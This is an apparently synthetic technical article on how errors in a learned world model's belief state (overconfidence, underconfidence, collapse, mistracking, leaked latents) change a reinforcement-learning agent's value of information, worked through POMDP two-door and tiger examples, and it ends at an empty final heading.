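# How errors in a learned world model's belief change an agent's information-seeking

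## Hidden state, beliefs and learned world models

In a partially observable environment, each observation shows an agent only part of the environment's state. A robot, for example, may see the corridor in front of it but not where it is in the building. The rest is the hidden state, which the agent has to infer from its observations and actions so far. This inference guides its choice of ordinary actions and determines how much it expects to gain from looking, asking or waiting before it commits to one. If the inference is wrong, the agent may seek information too rarely or too often, even if its choices are optimal given what it believes.

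In many current agents, a neural network called a world model performs the inference. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define this as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions. They add that when observations are partial, the model must also infer a belief-like state from the history. Judging whether a network does that well requires knowing the right answer, which an exact theory supplies for small problems.

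### The decision process and the belief

The theory's basic object is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
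- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set of observations Ω, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′.

The agent never receives s. It aims to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. The formalism does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both. For example, stopping to ask for directions takes time, and a driver who enters a dead end learns that the road does not go through.

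The agent carries a belief from step to step, which is a probability distribution b over the states. Kaelbling and colleagues reject carrying only the most probable state, because an agent that is unsure of the state should behave differently from one that is sure, even when both have the same best guess. If the belief is computed correctly, no further detail about past actions and observations would help the agent earn more reward.

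Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the new state by moving the old probabilities to wherever the action may have led. The factor O corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that would have made the observation likely. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

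In an example by the same authors, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent knows only that it is in one of the three plain cells. It tries to move east and does not see the goal.

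| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predicted, before observing | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Corrected, no goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The correction sets the probability of cell 3 to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.667. After the agent moves east a second time and again sees no goal, cell 4 has a probability of 0.736.

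A procedure that performs this update is a filter, and one that uses the environment's true T and O is the exact filter. An agent that plans on beliefs scores each action by its expected reward under the belief, Σₛ b(s)R(s, a), so it seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, explains that the agent cannot delude itself in this way if its filter is built correctly. A learned filter doesn't guarantee this. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which attaches a Bayes filter to a language model, states that with a learned model, the guarantees about the true environment are only as strong as the model's fidelity, and that none of them hold if the model is misspecified.

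### Two doors

The smallest useful case has two states, with a prize behind either the left or the right door. The agent receives a reward of +10 for opening the door with the prize and −10 for opening the other. Before choosing, it can look, which reveals where the prize is but gives a reward of −1. The agent's belief is a single number p, the probability that the prize is behind the left door. Looking changes p to 0 or 1 without changing the state of the world.

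This is a simpler version of the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate their method. In that problem, opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100, while listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. One sound moves an even belief to 0.85, and a second that agrees moves it to 0.97. A perfect look reveals the state at once, so the only question is at which values of p the agent should look. The answer depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain in return from observing before choosing, without subtracting the penalty for observing.

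### The recurrent state-space model

An agent that learns from camera images has neither T nor O, and nobody could list its states. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the architecture that most of the relevant experiments use, the recurrent state-space model or RSSM. It replaces the list of states with a latent state, a set of learned internal variables in two parts. The version in Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applied to more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, goes through these steps each time the agent acts:

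1. A recurrent network computes the memory hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) from the previous memory, the previous sampled latent and the last action. This step is deterministic.
2. From hₜ alone, a second network outputs the prior p(zₜ | hₜ), a distribution over what the latent will be, before the agent has seen anything new.
3. The observation xₜ arrives, and an encoder outputs the posterior q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The model draws one sample zₜ from it.
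4. From the pair (hₜ, zₜ), a decoder reconstructs the observation, a reward head predicts the reward, and a further head predicts whether the episode continues.

The deterministic and random parts of the state make up for each other's weaknesses. A purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. A purely random state tends to lose information over time because the model resamples it at every step. Hafner and colleagues found both parts crucial in their planning experiments.

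Steps 1 and 2 correspond loosely to the prediction in Bayes' rule, and step 3 to the correction. The exact filter derives its correction from T and O, whereas the RSSM's encoder is a separate network that has learned to output an approximate answer in one pass. This shortcut is called amortised inference. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* that an encoder of limited capacity leaves a gap between its posterior and the best one available under the same model. The exact filter also passes the whole distribution to the next step, while the RSSM passes only hₜ and one sample. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) points out that the posterior corrects only z. An observation affects the memory h only through the z that the model feeds into it, so h never receives anything the encoder leaves out of z.

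Researchers disagree about which part of the model's state to call the belief. *ELVIS* (2026) uses the term for the pair (h, z), while *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) uses it only for the random part. The choice matters to anyone who wants to infer the agent's uncertainty from its internal state.

The RSSM is no longer the only design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) compares it with variants that replace the recurrent network with a transformer or a structured state-space layer. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presents Dreamer 4, which has a new architecture and a new objective. Researchers have still examined the RSSM's errors more closely than those of other designs.

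### The training loss

Training never shows the model the true hidden state. It shows sequences of observations, actions and rewards, and adjusts the networks to make those sequences probable. The exact probability is out of reach, so training maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

ln p(x₁…x_T | a₁…a_T) ≥ Σₜ ( E[ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)] − E[KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ))] )

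The left-hand term in the bracket is reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given the latent state, assigns high probability to what the agent saw. Rewards enter through a matching term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior departs from the prior and is zero when the two are identical. Subtracting it penalizes the model for everything an observation adds to its prediction. In the two-door case, if a look turns an even prior into certainty, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

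Dreamer splits the KL term in two. A dynamics loss, with weight 1, pulls the prior towards the posterior, so that the model learns to predict. A representation loss, with weight 0.1, pulls the posterior towards the prior, so that the latents become easier to predict. On their own, the two losses have a degenerate optimum in which the latent is trivial to predict because it contains no information. Hafner and colleagues guard against this with free bits, which switches both losses off whenever the divergence is below 1 nat. Information from the observation is not penalised up to that limit, but the limit applies to everything new in the image, not just the fact that matters. To prevent spikes in the loss, they also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every prior and posterior, so that neither can become completely certain. This keeps some randomness in the latent but does not directly affect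 whether the agent's probabilities about a door are right. Such devices also do not fix the flaws in the bound itself.

### Learning to act in imagination

PlaNet (2018) planned at every step by sampling many candidate action sequences, running each through its model, and keeping the ones with the highest predicted reward. Dreamer instead trains a policy beforehand and then acts without lookahead.

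Dreamer trains its policy in imagination, meaning in rollouts that the world model generates by itself. Each rollout starts from a latent state that the model has inferred from stored experience, as described in *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which drops the decoder but leaves this part of DreamerV3 unchanged. The actor, the network that holds the policy, picks an action. The recurrent network then updates h, the model samples z from the prior, and the reward head predicts a reward. This loop runs for about fifteen steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond that horizon, and training shifts the actor towards actions that led to higher imagined returns than the critic had predicted. The actor learns only from imagined rollouts, while the critic also learns from replayed experience.

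During imagination, the model receives no observations and uses the prior in place of the posterior at every step, so if the transition network drops a piece of information, the policy cannot learn to use it. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* notes that the heads are also trained on posterior states, in which the latent already reflects the resulting observation, but are applied during imagination to prior states, in which it does not.

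Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured the loss in a simulated car that plans with an RSSM. They trained a probe, a small predictor that reads one chosen quantity out of a model's internal state, to tell whether an obstacle lay ahead. The probe ranked an obstacle scene above a clear one 85% of the time on posterior states, 79% after one imagined step and 71% after fifteen, where chance is 50%. The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the researchers gave it the obstacles' coordinates, and none when they removed the coordinates and the rules built on them. The planner also had its own uncertainty signal, the disagreement among five learned predictors, but this separated obstacle scenes from clear ones no better than chance. The result comes from a single trained model. Some of the decline may also come from the probe, which was trained only on posterior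 states, although that makes it harder to explain why the decline continued steadily with more imagined steps.

### Five ways for the belief to go wrong

A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements turn out to be true. For example, statements with a probability of 0.7 should be true 70% of the time.

**Overconfidence** is more certainty than the evidence warrants. A traveller who read the timetable once, months ago, walks to platform 4 without checking the board. In the two-door example, a clue supports p = 0.7 but the filter returns 0.95. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in RSSMs on simulated control tasks. Imagined rollouts that began in unfamiliar states drifted towards familiar ones, and the model's measured uncertainty fell while its predictions moved away from the truth. That uncertainty was epistemic, meaning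 it came from too little data or a poor model. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the world itself. Doubt about which door hides the prize fits neither label well, because looking removes it but more training does not. The finding is therefore a reason to suspect overconfident beliefs about hidden state, but the study did not measure those beliefs directly.

**Underconfidence** means that the filter returns a less certain belief than the evidence supports. For example, someone remembers locking the front door but goes back twice to check. The memory supports a 0.95 probability that the door is locked, but the filter returns 0.7.

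**Posterior collapse** is a degenerate optimum in which the latent stops carrying information from the observations, so it becomes perfectly predictable but useless. Free bits guard against this. In a collapsed model, the agent gives up reward to look and the observation shows the prize on the left, but p stays at 0.5.

In **mistracking**, the model took in the information but later lost it or confused it with something else, so its belief centres on the wrong value. For example, a driver who parked on level 3 this morning walks to yesterday's space on level 2. Similarly, the agent sees the prize on the left, but ten steps later its belief favours the right. Burchi and colleagues show a case from Memory Maze, a navigation test in which the agent must remember a maze's layout. DreamerV3 returns to its starting point and predicts surroundings that do not match what it saw there before.

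The last error is a **hidden variable that the model never represents**. A used-car buyer who has never heard that people wind odometers back has no belief, calibrated or not, about whether the mileage is honest. Good prediction does not rule this error out. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) gives the formal reason, which is that a latent state can forecast observations well and still discard distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. At the two doors, such a model has no variable for the prize's position. If the prize is equally often on either side, the model's reward head correctly learns an average payoff of zero for both doors, but the model has no p to check for calibration.

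## What looking is worth, and how a wrong belief changes it

An agent should look when it expects the look to improve its later choices by more than the look costs. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) put a price on information in this way. For an agent that plans on beliefs, the price is

VOI(b) = E_o[ maxₐ Q(b_o, a) ] − maxₐ Q(b, a)

Here b is the belief before the look, o is what the agent might see, and b_o is the belief it would hold after seeing o. Q(b, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a under belief b and then acts optimally. In the left-hand term, a ranges over everything the agent could do after the look, including looking again, and in the right-hand term, over everything it could do instead of looking.

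Kaelbling and colleagues write Q out in full:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b_o)

V(b_o) is the value of the best action at the next belief, and γ discounts later rewards. V is convex, so its average over two beliefs is never lower than its value at the belief midway between them. Under Bayes' rule, the possible later beliefs average to the present one, so a correctly calculated value of information (VOI) is never negative. It is zero if no possible observation would change what the agent does.

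A learned agent can get this calculation wrong in three ways. Its current belief b may be wrong. It may mispredict how an observation would change its belief, for example by treating an unreliable look as perfect. Or it may assign the wrong values to the beliefs it could reach, even if it predicts those beliefs correctly.

### The two doors solved

Let p be the probability that the more likely door is the right one, so p is at least 0.5. Opening that door immediately gives an average reward of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. A perfect look lets the agent open the right door every time, for a reward of 10. The difference, 20(1 − p), is the value of the look. Looking reduces the reward by 1, so the agent should look if p is below 0.95.

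If the evidence supports 0.80 but the filter returns 0.97, the agent calculates that a look is worth 0.6, so it opens the door without looking and expects to earn 9.4. On average it earns 6, and it would have earned 9 by looking first. The table gives this case and four others. Both probabilities are for the door that the learned filter favours.

| Evidence supports | Filter returns | The agent | It earns | The best plan earns |
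|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | opens | 6 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | opens | 0 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | looks | 9 | 9 |
| 0.97 | 0.80 | looks | 9 | 9.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | opens | −6 | 9 |

A needless look loses at most 1, and loses that much only if the agent could already have been certain. A missed look loses 20(1 − p) − 1, which reaches 9 at even odds. Mistracking can lose more than either, as in the bottom row, where the filter gives the wrong door the higher probability.

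This asymmetry between overconfidence and underconfidence holds only when looking reduces the reward by a small amount. If a look reduces the reward by c, an underconfident agent loses at most c by looking needlessly, and an overconfident agent loses at most 10 − c by not looking when it should. Once c is above 5, the underconfident agent has more to lose.

The size of a belief error is a poor predictor of how much utility the agent loses. If the filter returns 0.94 when the correct belief is 0.50, the agent loses nothing here, because it looks in either case. If the filter returns 0.96 when the correct belief is 0.94, the agent loses 0.2, because it wrongly stops looking. Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, therefore judge an approximate belief by the agent's expected loss of utility rather than by its distance from the true belief. *Vector-space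 Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) derives bounds from the same idea. Each plan is best over some region of beliefs, and an approximation does harm when it moves a belief into another plan's region. The plans that the agent could wrongly adopt form a "switch set", and the loss from a single approximation is at most the loss from the worst plan in that set. Bounding the loss for an agent that approximates at every step requires a larger set of plans. Someone testing an agent would therefore want to know how accurate its beliefs are near the point where it should stop looking, which average calibration does not show.

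### A look that can mislead

Now suppose each look shows the correct side only 85% of the time, as listening does in the tiger problem. If the agent starts from even odds, contradictory looks cancel out, so its belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more looks have pointed to one door than the other. The agent has to decide how large a lead to wait for.

| Lead before opening | Average number of looks | Chance of the right door | Average return |
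|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.97 | 6.71 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.995 | 5.65 |

The agent does best to keep looking until one answer has two more looks in its favor than the other. Two looks agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, so the agent needs 2/0.745, or about 2.7, looks on average. When two looks agree, they are right 97% of the time, which makes opening the door worth 9.40.

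A filter that counts every piece of evidence twice returns 0.97 after a single look, when the correct figure is 0.85. The agent then opens the door expecting 9.4 but gets 7 on average, or 6.0 after subtracting the penalty for looking. The filter also distorts the agent's predictions of how its belief will change, so before looking it values the first look at 9.4, when the true value is 7.7. Double counting thus makes the agent overvalue the first look and see no need for a second. People make a similar mistake. Mayskaya (2017) describes an experiment on a simple network of four people, who appeared not to consider that the information reaching them might be repeated. This was partly rational, given how the others deviated from optimal behaviour.

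The agent loses only 0.71 to double counting because the penalty for opening a wrong door is 10. In the tiger problem, the penalty is 100. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that an agent with one action left should open a door only if its belief that the door is safe is above 0.90. After one sound, the correct belief is 0.85, so the agent should listen again and accept the reward of −1 for listening. If it counts the sound twice, its belief rises to 0.97 and it opens the door, expecting about +6.7 but getting −6.5 on average.

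In the tiger problem, when the agent has two actions left, its best policy is to listen, whatever it believes. Opening a door places the tiger behind a random door again, so the agent would have to take its last action with no information about where the tiger is. An agent that looks for more information when it is nearly certain is therefore not necessarily underconfident.

Underconfidence does more damage with unreliable looks than with perfect ones. Suppose the filter gives each look half its proper weight, and the agent follows the policy that would be best for a correct belief, which is to open a door once the belief exceeds roughly 0.90. A lead of two now produces a belief of only 0.85, so the agent waits for a lead of three and earns 5.65. This is 1.06 less than the best plan earns, a bigger loss than double counting causes. Each needless look still loses at most 1, but there is no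 limit on how many the agent takes. If the filter forgets all but the latest look, its belief never exceeds 0.85 and the agent never opens a door.

Even an agent with a perfect filter can stop looking too early. At a belief of 0.85, a second look either agrees with the first, which leaves the choice unchanged, or contradicts it, which leaves even odds. If the agent had to open a door right after it, the second look would be worth nothing. Its true value is 1.71, all of it from the chance to keep looking if the two disagree. An agent whose value estimates leave out later looks therefore opens a door after one look and earns 6.0, the same as the agent that counts evidence twice. An observer could not tell from their behaviour alone which of them has the faulty belief.

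QMDP, a well-known shortcut, also gets its values wrong. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as ignoring the observation model when finding the optimal Q-values. The agent scores each action as if it could see the state from the next step onwards, then averages the scores over its belief. In the two-door problem, looking scores 9 at every belief, which is right for a perfect look. But suppose the agent can also wait, which reduces its reward by 0.5 and reveals nothing. QMDP gives waiting a score of 9.5, because it treats the prize's position as visible after any action. The agent therefore waits, and because its belief hasn't changed, it keeps waiting.

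### Bounds on the loss

Exact figures like these are available only for tiny problems. For larger ones, theorists have derived upper limits on how much return an agent can lose through errors in its belief.

McAllester and Singh (2013), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, consider an agent that updates its belief with the true T and O but simplifies the result at every step to save computation. The small errors could pile up over time. They do not if the hidden state mixes, which means that for any action, the distributions over next states from any two starting states overlap by at least some amount η. Random movement in the world then makes old errors irrelevant, just as it makes old knowledge stale. If each simplification adds at most ε bits of KL divergence, a theorem by Boyen and Koller keeps the expected divergence from the exact belief below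 ε/η at all times. McAllester and Singh turn this into a limit on lost return:

loss ≤ δ + 3R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(2ε/η)

The planner's own error is δ, and R_max is the largest reward. The limit is very loose. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 10, η = 0.5 and an error of 0.01 bits per step, the term for the belief is 600, although no policy could earn more than 100. To reduce that term to 10, the error would have to be about 0.000003 bits per step. The formula is more useful for showing what makes errors persist. The prize behind the door does not move, so η is zero and this limit does not apply. A second theorem of theirs does not require mixing, but its limit grows linearly with time.

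A learned world model has the further problem that its T and O are themselves wrong. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, separate the two sources of loss:

loss ≤ 2βL/(1 − β)² · Δ + 2L · Σₜ βᵗ E[W₁(zₜ, π̂ₜ)]

Here β is the discount factor, Δ measures how far the learned model's rule for the next belief departs from the true rule, W₁ is a distance between the exact belief zₜ and the agent's belief π̂ₜ, and L measures how steeply value changes with belief. The Δ term is the loss from planning with a wrong model, and it remains even if the agent tracks the hidden state perfectly. The other term is the loss from holding a wrong belief.

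When the agent also filters with the wrong model, each step carries over at most K₂ times the expected gap between the two beliefs and adds a new error. If K₂ is below 1, the gap levels off. The bound requires a compact state space, costs that change smoothly with the state, and βK₂ below 1. For a hidden state that never changes, K₂ is 3 minus twice the overlap between what the agent would observe in different states. If the agent got an 85% accurate look at every step, the overlap would be 0.3 and K₂ would be 2.4. The bound would then hold only for β below 0.42, which means the agent would have to care less than half as much about the next step as about this one.

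This fading of old errors is called filter stability. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) defines it to mean that the distance between the beliefs produced by any two histories shrinks at every step. An error in the initial belief then decays exponentially. The property can come from a mixing state or from sufficiently noisy observations. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) describes a stable filter as one that corrects a wrong initialisation as measurements accumulate. An overconfident agent may never make those measurements. At the two doors, one perfect look would correct a filter that starts at 0.97 by mistake, but that belief keeps the agent from looking.

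Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues have a result that covers hidden states that stay put. They call a summary of the agent's history an approximate information state if it predicts the next reward, and its own next value, to within fixed errors. A belief qualifies if its total absolute difference from the exact belief is at most ε after every possible history. The loss is then at most

2ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) + 6γε‖r‖/(1 − γ)²

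where ‖r‖ is the largest reward or penalty in absolute terms. Starting from even odds, the double-counting filter is never off by more than 0.24, or 0.12 for each door. With γ = 0.9 and ‖r‖ = 10, the formula allows a loss of about 1,340, while the actual loss without discounting is 0.71. These results guarantee that a good enough filter leads to good enough behaviour, but they cannot predict what a given error will cost a given agent.

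### Learners who are too sure

The bounds take the error in the belief as given. Economists have studied how such an error affects the demand for information and whether experience corrects the error. They study people or idealised learners, so their findings apply to world models only by analogy.

According to a model summarised by the Berlin School of Economics, people who think their prior beliefs are very precise see less value in new information and therefore update less. A preregistered experiment confirmed that this overprecision reduces updating. The model also predicts that overprecise people respond more strongly to the cost of information. The preregistered analysis did not find this, but a finer-grained one did. By contrast, an agent that is overconfident in its source, treating an 85% accurate look as perfect, overvalues the first look and then sees no reason for another.

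More experience can make an agent's beliefs less accurate. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) tests a theory about people who overrate their own ability. In the theory, an overconfident student gets lower marks than expected and concludes that the professor fails to credit correct answers. The student then makes less effort, gets even lower marks, and trusts the marking even less. In the experiment, overconfident subjects put in less effort, and their beliefs about the marker became less accurate as they learnt.

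*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) finds that such beliefs reinforce themselves under overconfidence and counteract themselves under underconfidence, so overconfidence is more stable when a learner can switch to a rival model. The result assumes a learner who is completely certain of a wrong value for their own ability and learns only about a teammate's ability. World-model training adjusts all the networks together, so it does not fix any quantity in this way. A simpler reason to expect overconfidence to last in a world-model agent is that an agent that skips looks collects little data on what they would have shown.

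### Learning to look from returns alone

A policy can behave well without calculating any of this. At the two doors, looking first earns 9 and guessing earns 0, so a policy that has some memory and is trained on the rewards it actually receives can learn to look without representing p.

Theory supports this objection to a point. Subramanian and colleagues show that the belief is only one of many summaries sufficient for acting optimally. In one of their examples, an operator can't see how worn a machine is, but can pay to inspect it and then repair or replace it. The operator needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. Standard reinforcement learning can find a good schedule from these two facts, even when the wear rate and inspection cost are unknown.

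Some guarantees also cover agents that learn from raw histories. *Approximate Information State Based Convergence Analysis Of Recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learning on a recurrent summary of the history converges in the tabular setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for each case. The quality of the resulting policy depends on the quality of the summary. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) gives a similar result for an agent that remembers only a fixed window of recent observations and actions, and *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) extends the approach to methods that learn a policy directly.

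These window methods rely on filter stability to come close to the optimum. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) shows that, under this condition, the mismatch with the exact filter shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. This guarantee does not apply when the prize stays in one place. If the agent looked twenty steps ago and its window covers only the last ten, it can't use what it saw.

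Training on real returns can make up for a miscalibrated filter, provided the filter still distinguishes situations that call for different actions. Suppose the filter returns 0.97 whenever the evidence supports 0.80. Opening a door at "0.97" then earns only 6 on average, so the policy learns to look instead. The number is wrong, but it still identifies the situation. This no longer works if the filter also returns 0.97 when the evidence supports 0.99, because the policy must then treat the two cases alike. If they are equally common, its best course is to look every time the filter returns 0.97, which gives up 0.8 in expected return whenever the evidence supported 0.99.

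Learning from returns can also take a great deal of experience. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, had a language model write a POMDP as a program, starting from ten hand-collected trajectories. Their agent uses this program to track an explicit belief and plan over it. On small grid-world and puzzle tasks, it was competitive with DreamerV3 and PPO-GRU, a recurrent policy trained without a world model. Both had 330 times as many online episodes. But much of the agent's advantage came from the language model's prior knowledge, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of an explicit belief. Performance fell when the researchers withheld the meaning of what was in the environment.

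The objection applies least to the agents discussed here. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between training a policy on targets from real data and on targets from planning with a model. Dreamer's actor learns only from imagined rollouts, so the world model generates the returns that teach it whether to look. If looking does not lead to better choices in those rollouts, the actor learns that looking wastes reward, no matter how much it would have earned in the real environment.

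## Where the agent holds its uncertainty, and whether imagination rewards looking

Dreamer's actor learns in imagination, so whether it learns to gather information depends on the inputs it receives there. In the exact theory its input would be the belief, but no single variable in an RSSM serves as the belief, and researchers apply the word to different parts of the model. Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026), in *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, use it for a deterministic memory vector and put the predicted uncertainty in a separate random latent. Their robot completed 77.5% of its tasks with this memory and 32.5% without it, but they did not test whether it would give up anything to gather information.

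### Three places for one doubt

Take the two doors at even odds, before any look. An RSSM can hold the doubt about the prize in three places:

- **The memory h.** This is a fixed vector with no spread of its own, but its numbers can encode p, or a fact that determines p, such as "no look yet".
- **The spread of the posterior.** The encoder gives half its probability to latents that mean "left" and half to latents that mean "right", and the model draws one.
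- **The noise in predicted transitions.** The current latent says nothing about the prize, and the model predicts a 50% chance that a look will show it on the left.

The transition noise depends on the memory, because the model computes its prior from h. If h doesn't encode p, the prior cannot predict the look correctly. Uncertainty in the posterior's spread is harder for the actor to use, since the actor normally receives one sample rather than the distribution. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2022) observe in *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-Cost Approach for Improving Exploration* that most agents with a world model use either a single sample or the mean.

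A simple test separates the last two places. Take one real history, draw many latents from the posterior, and run many imagined looks from each. Let Y be 1 if an imagined look shows the prize on the left and 0 otherwise. Its variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = E_z[ Var(Y | h, z) ] + Var_z( E[Y | h, z] )

The left-hand part is the variation among looks that start from the same latent, which comes from transition noise. The right-hand part is the variation between latents, which comes from the posterior's spread. The two should add up to 0.25 at even odds. If both are close to zero, the model treats the prize's position as known, which is correct after a perfect look but overconfident before one.

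A probe trained to predict the exact filter's p from h alone can test whether h records how strong the evidence is. The histories should contain evidence of different strengths, such as one 85% reliable sound in some and two that agree in others. An observation reaches h one step late, so the probe should read h from the step after the evidence arrived. A good fit would show that the information is available to the actor, but not that the actor uses it.

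### Two agents at even odds

Suppose the latent contains no information about the prize's position until the agent looks. If the imagined actor opens a door at once, the model predicts +10 half the time and −10 half the time, for an average of 0. If the actor looks first, it loses 1, and the prior gives equal probability to seeing the prize on the left and on the right. The model draws one of these, say left, and the memory stores it. The actor then opens the left door and the reward head predicts +10. The rollout earns 9 whichever side the model draws, so training shifts the actor towards looking. The real return is also 9. The model treats the prize's position as undecided until the agent looks, but this doesn't change the value of looking.

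Now suppose the sampled latent already encodes "left" or "right" before any look, and the rest of the model treats it as true. In imagination, the actor earns 10 whenever it opens the door the latent specifies. Looking first earns only 9, so the actor learns never to look. In the real environment, the encoder has no evidence about where the prize is, so it samples "left" or "right" with equal probability. The agent opens a random door and earns 0 on average.

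In this second case, the latent leaks the hidden state to the actor. The posterior can still be perfectly calibrated, because the encoder gives each door a probability of 0.5, so a calibration test on the posterior would not detect the leak.

A model that learns only from what the agent observed should not end up with a leak. Its encoder sees past and present observations but no later ones, the restriction behind what researchers call the conditioning gap. Before the agent looks, the encoder's label "left" therefore matches the prize's real location only half the time. With enough data, the other networks learn that the label predicts nothing, and the uncertainty moves into the transition noise. The leak lasts only if the latents in training contain information the agent won't have when it acts. This happens when the encoder receives the simulator's true state, or when it uses smoothing,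 which lets a look at step 5 inform the latent at step 1. It could also happen when the store of experience is small, because the encoder can memorise which door held the prize if each episode's opening image has some recognisable detail.

Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reinformed Dreamer*, built a system that comes close to having the leak. Their RSSM has two encoders, one that receives privileged information, such as the agent's exact position, and one that receives only the ordinary observations. The prior learns to match both. Since imagination draws its latents from the prior, an imagined latent could encode a particular door before the agent has looked.

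Training should protect the actor, because the memory always updates from the ordinary encoder's sample during training. If that sample is a guess, the model learns that guesses do not predict rewards, so immediately opening a door earns 0 in imagination too. This protection could fail if the ordinary encoder learned a separate code for "unknown". The memory would then have received "left" in training only after real looks, so it might process an imagined "left" as if the agent had really looked.

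In all but four environments, Lambrechts and colleagues' agent matched or beat both ordinary Dreamer and an earlier version with privileged information. But they did not test information-seeking separately. In two of their three sets of tasks, hill walking and velocity control, the agent receives the useful observation at every step, whatever it does.

The leaked-state argument is a derivation, and a search found no experiments that isolate it in a latent world model. The closest published statement is in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019). Its actor reads the history of observations and actions but not the sampled latent, because access to the latent could make the actor over-optimistic. Its critic does read the latent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation gives up some benefits of a full POMDP solver, such as reducing uncertainty. In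 the two-door example, a critic that reads only the prize's position gives a state the same value whether or not the agent knows where the prize is.

### A stronger form of the QMDP mistake

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, makes a milder form of the same mistake. It treats the state as visible from the next step, while an agent with a leaked sample acts as if it sees the state already. If Q(s, a) is the return from action a for an agent that can see the state, the two scores are:

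QMDP: maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Leaked sample: Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Q(s, a)

QMDP has to choose one action for all the states the agent considers possible. The leaked sample lets the actor choose the best action for each state separately, so the actor's score is never lower than QMDP's. At the two doors, the actor's score is 10 for every value of p, so the value of information is zero even when the agent knows nothing.

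*Learning to Gather Information via Imitation* (2016) gives a QMDP-type rule for an agent that does not know the map of its world, and calls the rule effective for gathering information, though not optimal. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) explains that QMDP does well where the belief becomes more certain no matter what the agent does. As a counterexample, it describes a robot that should flip a light switch before heading for the door. An oracle that already sees everything has no reason to flip the switch, so a robot that learns by imitating the oracle never flips it either.

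*QMDP-Net* (2017) reports that a QMDP robot with the correct model succeeded in 63.2% of trials in a 29 × 29 maze. When both of the states it might move to had a lower expected value than its present one, it stayed where it was, gathered no information and remained stuck. Multiplying the penalty for staying by 20 raised success only to 65.0%. Success reached 93.0% when the penalty for staying was 50 times the original and the penalty for turning right was ten times the original. The altered rewards were wrong but made up for a planning rule that gave the robot no reason to seek information, so good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent values information correctly.

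### Plans that cannot react

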